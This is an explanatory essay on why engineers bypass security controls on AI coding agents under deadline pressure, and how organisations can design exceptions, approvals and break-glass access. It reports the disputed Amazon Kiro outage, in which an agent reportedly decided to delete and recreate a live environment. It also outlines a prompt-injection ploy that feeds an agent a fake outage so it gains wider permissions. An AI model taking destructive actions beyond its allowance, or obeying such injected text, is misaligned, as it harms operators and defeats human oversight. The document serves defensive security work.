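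The mechanism is plausible, and the forgotten allow rule from May shows how a shortcut could become permanent. But Rehberger supports his argument with examples, such as agents wiping a live database, and doesn't follow any organisation over time to see whether its standards slipped. He also writes that developers may be unaware of the danger or may accept it, neither of which is quite what Vaughan found. People can't get used to a danger they never knew about, and those who knowingly accept it fit Feynman's account better than hers.

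Other writers use "normalisation of deviance" even more loosely. The hospital interview study, for example, applies it to aggressive behaviour towards colleagues. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on the subject in high-risk industries and found mostly conceptual work, done in isolation and without a shared theory. Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators look for normalised deviance after a disaster and usually find some, while few people study organisations that broke their rules in the same way and never had an accident.

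The term explains very little if it covers every bad habit that people tolerate. A stricter definition would require evidence that people once treated the behaviour as a problem and stopped doing so because no harm followed. Owen's team would qualify if its older members remember asking for permission before each release. If the team has always opened the network, it may never have understood the risk, and an explanation might help. Karl doesn't qualify, because he opened the network again after a clear warning.

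A team that has become used to a danger will probably say, truthfully, that it has opened the network 50 times without trouble. The company then has to show why that record proves little. If opening the network carried a 1 in 100 chance of a leak each time, the team would still have about a 60% chance of doing it 50 times without one.

### Shadow security

Many people who break a security rule are trying to be secure. All 118 employees in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. They still broke rules, mostly because the approved way was slow or didn't work. Fifty-three said security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 had turned to unapproved methods as a result. Thirty-eight had found their own solutions because IT support was too slow. Thirteen described people using colleagues'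 accounts while they waited for access, including a new team member whose access took about four months to arrive, by which time he was about to leave.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the protections that staff devise when they think they can't follow the official ones. For example, an employee without an encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the files afterwards. Deleting them was better than leaving them there, but it didn't protect the data if the stick went missing on the way. The researchers warn that such measures create a false sense of security, because people guard against the risks they understand.

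Managers often passed these habits on. Fifty-seven participants said they made sense of security by talking to their manager or colleagues, but none of the three managers in the study had received security training. This can leave two teams in the same company with very different ideas of what the rules allow.

The participants answered an advertisement in a company newsletter, and the interviewers didn't press them to admit breaking rules, so the counts are only a rough guide to how common each practice was. The study also predates AI agents, but an engineer working with one could do something similar. Before opening the network on release night, the engineer might move the password file out of the agent's reach. That protects the passwords, but the agent can still download a malicious package.

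Kirlappos and colleagues recommend learning from these substitutes instead of trying to eliminate them. They didn't test whether this makes companies more secure, but the advice seems sound. If several teams already remove passwords before opening the network, the company could require that step for an approved exception and add a check on packages to cover what the teams missed.

### An exception record

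An exception record needs five things. The entries below are for an invented exception on release night.

| Field | Example | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The release needs one package that our approved sources don't have yet | Keeping the exception after the package becomes available |
| Owner | Ana on the release team, with approval from the security engineer on duty | An exception that nobody feels entitled to close |
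| Scope | One server address, for this project, on Ana's machine | A single download turning into an open network |
| Substitute protection | No passwords or customer data in the session, which Ana checked at 11.30 pm | Removing a protection and putting nothing in its place |
| End date | 9 am tomorrow, when the setting changes back by itself | Forgotten exceptions |

The substitute protection field is probably the easiest to fill in badly. Before the July incidents, Anthropic could have written "sealed environment" there and been wrong. The entry should include who checked the protection and when, and a long exception needs more than one check.

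The end date works best if the software enforces it. With only a reminder, the exception stays in place when the owner is too busy to act. Automatic expiry can interrupt a job that still needs the exception, so the owner should get a warning in time to ask for a renewal. The record also has to match the real setting. NASA's tracking system showed the O-ring problem as closed while the seals were still eroding, and reviewers trusted the system. A company that has locked its settings can avoid most of this risk by allowing changes only through the record.

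Records of exceptions also help administrators correct the controls. If engineers ask for the same server 30 times in three months, the administrator should check it properly and probably add it to the approved list. If exceptions go undocumented, the administrator hears no complaints about the list and concludes that it works.

### Does paperwork drive exceptions underground?

An engineer who can open the network in five seconds will be reluctant to fill in a ten-minute form. If a company requires the form, staff may open the network just as often and learn not to mention it, leaving a register that looks orderly but is incomplete. This objection is serious because people at the multinational company borrowed accounts rather than wait for the slow official route to access.

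However, those employees were avoiding delay, and recording an exception doesn't have to cause any. The company can let low-risk exceptions take effect as soon as the engineer records them and review them the next morning, so that only dangerous ones wait for a person's approval. Software can fill in the project, machine, setting and time, leaving the engineer to type a reason, confirm the substitute protection and accept a default end date, which might take a minute. In emergencies where even a minute is too long, engineers need break-glass access and should write the explanation afterwards.

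Abandoning records wouldn't bring the exceptions into the open either. The workarounds that Kirlappos and colleagues found were already hidden, partly because staff had no effective way to tell the security team that a rule didn't work. Eight participants said nobody seemed to take any notice when they raised a concern. A team that gets a useful answer when it registers an exception has a reason to register the next one.

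A company can also test whether its exception form is too much trouble. Suppose a scan finds 40 machines with open network access and the register lists 25 of them, leaving 15 undocumented. If the company shortens the form and the number of undocumented machines falls to 4, the form was probably part of the problem. If the number stays at 15, people may be afraid of what happens to those who register, and the company could offer a few weeks in which anyone can record an existing exception without penalty.

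The scan won't find workarounds because the control is still on. The company has to ask engineers what they do when the network limit blocks them, and it will get better answers if the person asking can change the limit.

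## Bypass under deadline and emergency pressure

Engineers who open an agent's network access on release night usually have nothing against security. Something else is urgent and the control is in the way. Pressure is anything that raises the cost, to the engineer, of keeping a control on. It has at least four sources:

- A deadline sets a time after which finished work loses much of its value.
- In a live outage, harm is already happening and grows with every minute of delay.
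- An adoption target rewards people for using AI, whether or not it suits the task.
- The running cost of a control is the time and effort it takes on an ordinary day.

Managers can move many deadlines, but they can't postpone an outage. A company can drop its adoption targets because it sets them itself. Small, routine delays, such as losing ten minutes, are the easiest to overlook because nobody holds a meeting about them.

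### Rasmussen's model

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how ordinary pressure can lead to accidents without anyone deciding to be unsafe. He pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push staff away from financial failure, and staff avoid overload by looking for easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety limit.

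People constantly make small changes to how they do a job, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They tend to keep the changes that save time or effort. Snook uses "practical drift" to describe local practice moving away from the written rule, and Rasmussen's model adds a reason for it to move in a dangerous direction.

Several layers of protection can hide the movement. If a team opens its agent's network access while the agent's credentials are still narrow, probably nothing goes wrong, and the team concludes that opening the network is harmless. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see the combined effect of their decisions. He argues that preventing the final mistake in such a case only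 postpones the accident, because some other ordinary variation will cause it later.

The model fits the accidents Rasmussen discusses, but it has no numbers, so a company can't use it to work out how fast its teams are drifting or how close they are to the limit.

Rasmussen's account suggests why adding a safety margin or running a safety campaign can disappoint. People may adapt to the margin and use it up, as he thinks drivers do with anti-lock brakes, and a campaign counters cost pressure only while it lasts. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. For a coding agent, that could mean a display showing whether the network is open and which passwords the agent can read. An engineer who sees "network open, 3 customer passwords readable" at 11.20 knows more about the danger than one who sees only a failed download.

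### A limited budget of effort

From 17 interviews in two companies, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) concluded in *The Compliance Budget* that people weigh the burdens and benefits of security as they perceive them, and will spend only a limited amount of effort on it. They want organisations to manage that effort as carefully as money. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the idea, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measured one and that it builds up over successive tasks.

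A new control can cause people to bypass an unrelated old one. Suppose an engineer will tolerate 30 minutes of security work a day. Permission prompts take 10 minutes, signing in to systems takes another 10, and the network limit blocks one harmless download, which takes 10 minutes to sort out. Then the company introduces a form that also takes 10 minutes. The total is now 40, so the engineer drops one of the controls, probably whichever is easiest to avoid.

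The 30-minute figure is invented, and 17 interviews can't establish that anyone has a fixed limit. People may also make more effort when they think the danger is real. But a company can use the idea to ask, before it adds a control, what engineers will stop doing to make room for it.

### A deadline in a survey

In *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) studied what people do when security and a deadline conflict, drawing on 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey of 1,256 employees. In one scenario, a group had to share a large set of restricted files before a deadline, but some members lacked access, and arranging it would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to everyone on the group's mailing list. The same people rated this 4 out of 5 for severity, so they weren't choosing it out of ignorance.

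Their comments suggest why. Most described the consequences of missing the deadline as certain and severe, and the security breach as only a possible problem. An engineer on release night is in the same position, because the customer will definitely notice if the new version is missing at midnight but may never learn about a leaked password.

The 32.6% is easy to misread because all four options in the scenario broke the rules. An even split would have given each option 25%, and the survey can't show how many people would have waited a week. Everyone was also given a deadline, so the survey can't show how much difference the time pressure made. A company could test that on its own engineers by describing the blocked download to all of them and mentioning the midnight release to a random half, though it would still be measuring what people say they'd do.

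The evidence on deadlines is even thinner for AI agents. It consists of little more than the practitioner in Salerno's study who would ship unread work with three hours left.

### Barcodes on doorframes

Hospitals provide better evidence of what people actually do. Many use barcode systems in which a nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the medicine, and the computer warns if they don't match. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of computer logs from four hospitals.

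They found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses carried several patients' pre-scanned medicines at once. Others fixed copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, equipment carts or their own belts, so they could scan the codes without going to the patient. This defeats the purpose of the check, which is to make sure the right patient gets the medicine.

Nurses could also officially override the system by giving a reason, and the computer recorded each override. They did this for 31,772 of 307,698 doses, or 10.3%. In 24,620 of those overrides, they reported that the barcode wouldn't scan, without specifying why. In another 5,062, the medicine had no readable barcode. Some barcodes were torn or smudged, and some were covered by a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

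The two main categories that covered emergencies and clashes with the pace of work accounted for only 294 overrides, less than 1%. If the logged reasons are accurate, broken equipment and poor labels caused far more overrides than emergencies did. But a nurse in a hurry might well report a scanning failure because it's the easiest explanation to give. The log also misses scans of the barcode on the doorframe, because the computer records them as successful checks.

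Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of bypasses, including dead batteries, carts too big for patients' rooms and too few staff. Most of these are everyday problems that urgency makes harder to tolerate. A company that investigates bypasses only after big releases could miss the faulty control that got its engineers into the habit.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions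 as the person using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally require one.

A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this was one of at least two outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention. The employee called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects much of this. It says the event affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". It attributes the December outage to a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. In a statement to The Stack, it said the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users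 configure it otherwise.

These accounts assign blame differently, but both could be true. The agent may have chosen a drastic repair, as the newspaper says, and a person's excessive permissions may have made it possible, as Amazon says. The mandatory peer review and staff training that AWS added afterwards would help with either problem. The Stack pointed out that the company hadn't said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

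The case looks like an example of pressure because Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption, according to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also mentions the goal while describing how the company pushed staff to use Kiro.

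However, the case doesn't prove that pressure caused the outage. The accounts don't show that the engineers were in a hurry or that they used Kiro because of the target, which a developer could meet with one small, closely supervised task a week. They don't describe a bypass either, because nobody required a second approval. The outage is evidence that broad permissions are risky without a second approval, but it is a single incident whose details are disputed.

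### Adoption targets after Kiro

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal note in which Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported a new approval rule, but Amazon denied introducing one. It said only one incident involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

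Controlled friction makes sense given the compliance budget, whatever Amazon did in practice. If engineers will tolerate only so many checks, a company should put them on changes that could take down the checkout rather than on changes to a test page.

By October, Amazon's engineering leaders were openly criticising measures such as AI adoption and token usage (roughly, how much text the models process). Terkowitz's (2026) memo to staff, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, called them "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. It didn't mention loosened security controls, so it isn't evidence that the earlier target led to them. The memo also says that these measures correlate well with results, and tells engineers who haven't adopted AI to do so as soon as possible. Staff could reasonably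 conclude that they will still be under pressure to use AI even if the percentage target is dropped.

If a company does want an adoption target, it could count only sessions that ran with the approved controls on. That would at least stop it from rewarding people for sessions that ran without them.

### Anthropic slows down

Anthropic imposed its month-long freeze on training environments in April 2026 partly because it was producing new ones faster than it could review them. One group rebuilt the review process while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. A freeze like this gives people time for this work and also removes the pressure to rush, because nobody can get ahead by getting a new environment through quickly.

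Anthropic's security team began a separate effort in early April, after concluding that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to security and safeguards. Product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems.

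Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This was better than setting a fixed end date, which would have created a deadline and given the engineers a reason to leave awkward repairs unfinished.

Anthropic suspects that its work on training environments prevented more severe incidents, but it has no comparison that could show whether the freeze did so. It doesn't say what it lost through the delays. The effort also missed the security tests run in outside partners' environments, where the misconfigured internet connection went unnoticed until July. Slowing down gives people more time to find problems, but only in the systems they check. Anthropic could also choose to postpone its features, whereas a small supplier whose contract has a penalty clause may have less choice.

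### A cheaper safe route

On release night, the engineer can open the network in seconds, while approval can take up to an hour. At 11.20, with 40 minutes left, waiting for approval may mean missing the deadline. If the security engineer on duty can check the package and approve one address in 10 minutes, the download can start at 11.30, leaving little reason to bypass the control.

Fast approval is only useful if the reviewer actually checks the package. A tired security engineer who approves every request in two minutes would let a fake package through almost as reliably as an open network would. A store of already examined packages would shorten the check, and the team could avoid the late call by testing its downloads that afternoon.

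Someone has to pay for the staff time this preparation takes. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) observes that organisations often expect busy staff to find time for security training themselves and justify it to their managers. It proposes that the security team negotiate paid working time for the training. The afternoon test could be handled the same way, as scheduled work in the release plan, so that it doesn't depend on someone remembering and volunteering to do it.

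Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, made the safe route easier by using Claude Code's automated action check. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer there who wanted the speed of skipping permission prompts without the danger. He now uses the check for most work, but verifies each action by hand when a session can change production systems. Gusto also limits what its agents can reach through connected tools, and these limits apply before the check runs. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated the prompts, but the company thought it was too dangerous to skip them, so one engineer had begun building his own automated check.

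About 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained at least one blocked action. Vorwerck takes this as a sign that the check is working, but the figure doesn't separate useful blocks from false ones. The article, which is Anthropic's own publicity, supports the idea that people will take a safe route when it's nearly as fast, but it doesn't report how many Gusto engineers skipped permission checks before and after the change.

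It also shows a hint of the adaptation Rasmussen described. The Nuro engineer now runs three or four sessions in parallel, and once left an agent working from 10 pm to 5 am. That may be a good use of the time saved, but the engineer has used some of the added safety to give agents more work with less supervision.

### Settings that one person can't change

If the company locks the network limit, the engineer can't open it at 11.20. This is the most dependable remedy against a simple bypass, but it doesn't remove the deadline. An engineer with no quick route to approval may get the package onto the machine some other way, and a scan that would have found the opened limit could miss this workaround.

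A rule that two people must agree gives less protection if both have the same reason to approve. A teammate faces the same deadline and also wants to finish for the night. On release night, the second person should therefore be someone outside the team, such as the security engineer on duty, who loses nothing if the release waits until morning. For the same reason, it matters whom AWS counts as a peer.

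### Stopping the release

Suppose the newest team member notices at 11.25 that the package appeared online only yesterday. If they have authority to stop the release, they can do so without first proving that the package is malicious. Restarting should be harder, because an unnecessary restart could do much more harm than a few hours' delay. It might require both the release manager and the security engineer to agree.

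A new employee who has the authority on paper to stop a release may still not use it while eight colleagues wait. An organisation can show that it means it by commending people, as happened on the Carl Vinson with the sailor whose lost tool halted flight operations. A company can also check how often anyone has stopped a release. No stops in 50 releases might mean that nothing was wrong, or that people don't believe they're allowed to stop one.

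What employees believe the organisation wants depends heavily on their managers. Employees in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues thought the organisation would prefer a security breach to a complete halt in work, and managers who took the survey gave similar answers. The researchers also mention a company that threatens instant dismissal for breaking its main security rules, but would have to dismiss half its workforce every month if it carried out the threat. Staff there would learn far more from what managers tolerate than from the policy.

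On release night, a leader who accepts the delay tells the customer at 11.30 pm that the new version will arrive at 9 am, and doesn't blame the team for it afterwards. Since that leader may be asleep, the release manager needs permission in advance to move the deadline. It's easier still to promise the version for "Tuesday" instead of midnight on Monday, unless the customer needs it by midnight.

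### Break-glass access

Some situations can't wait for approval. Break-glass access is emergency access that authorised people can use at once under a rule written beforehand, whereas an ordinary exception needs a person to approve it first. The access is logged, time-limited and reviewed afterwards. For the network limit, it might open one address for 30 minutes, alert the security engineer and then close automatically.

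A simple calculation can help to decide when it's justified. Let d be the cost of each minute of delay, t the minutes needed for normal approval, q the chance that opening the control leads to a serious loss, and L the size of that loss. Emergency access is worth taking when:

d × t > q × L

Suppose a payment system is down, each minute costs $2,000, and approval takes 20 minutes. Waiting for approval costs $40,000. If bypassing the control carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $200,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000, so the engineer should bypass it. Now suppose the risk is the same on a release night, but waiting moves delivery from midnight to 9 am and costs the company a $1,000 discount. The engineer should wait, because $1,000 is less than the $2,000 expected loss.

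These figures are invented, and changing them can change the answer on release night. If the chance of a loss were 1 in 500, the expected loss would be only $400, and opening the network would look sensible. An engineer who badly wants to finish is likely to find 1 in 500 convincing. The company should therefore decide in advance, when no one is under pressure, which situations count as emergencies. A late release generally shouldn't count as one.

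The hospital override was close to break-glass access, since a nurse could use it immediately and had to give a reason, which the system logged. It also shows how emergency access can become routine, because an override used for one dose in ten is part of the normal process. If a team uses break-glass access every week, the company should find out what is wrong with the normal route before accusing anyone of abuse.

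### When nobody can bypass the control

A control with no emergency override can cause harm, which is a good argument against locking every control completely. If a patient urgently needs a drug and the barcode is torn, a machine that stops is more dangerous than one a nurse can override. A rule that requires two approvals could prolong an outage if the second approver is on a plane.

The argument for allowing bypass in an emergency is weaker for controls that apply only to an agent. If the sandbox stops an agent from restarting the payment system, an engineer with the right access can restart it by hand. A company can therefore make an agent's limits harder to override than the limits on the people responding to an emergency. Engineers may become less able to step in if they come to depend on agents for repairs and forget how to do them, so the company should occasionally rehearse a repair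 without an agent.

Attackers can also exploit emergency access. An attacker could use a prompt injection to tell an agent that there is an outage and that it needs wider permissions immediately. Only a person should be able to use break-glass access, and only after confirming the outage from a source that the agent can't edit. The mechanism should also work when the company's main systems are down, because nobody can reach an approval page hosted on a failed network.

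Some agent controls don't need an emergency bypass. Switching off an agent's logs would rarely speed up a repair, and it would remove evidence the team needs afterwards. Controls that stop an agent from deleting backups don't need a bypass either, because the team is most likely to need those backups during an outage.
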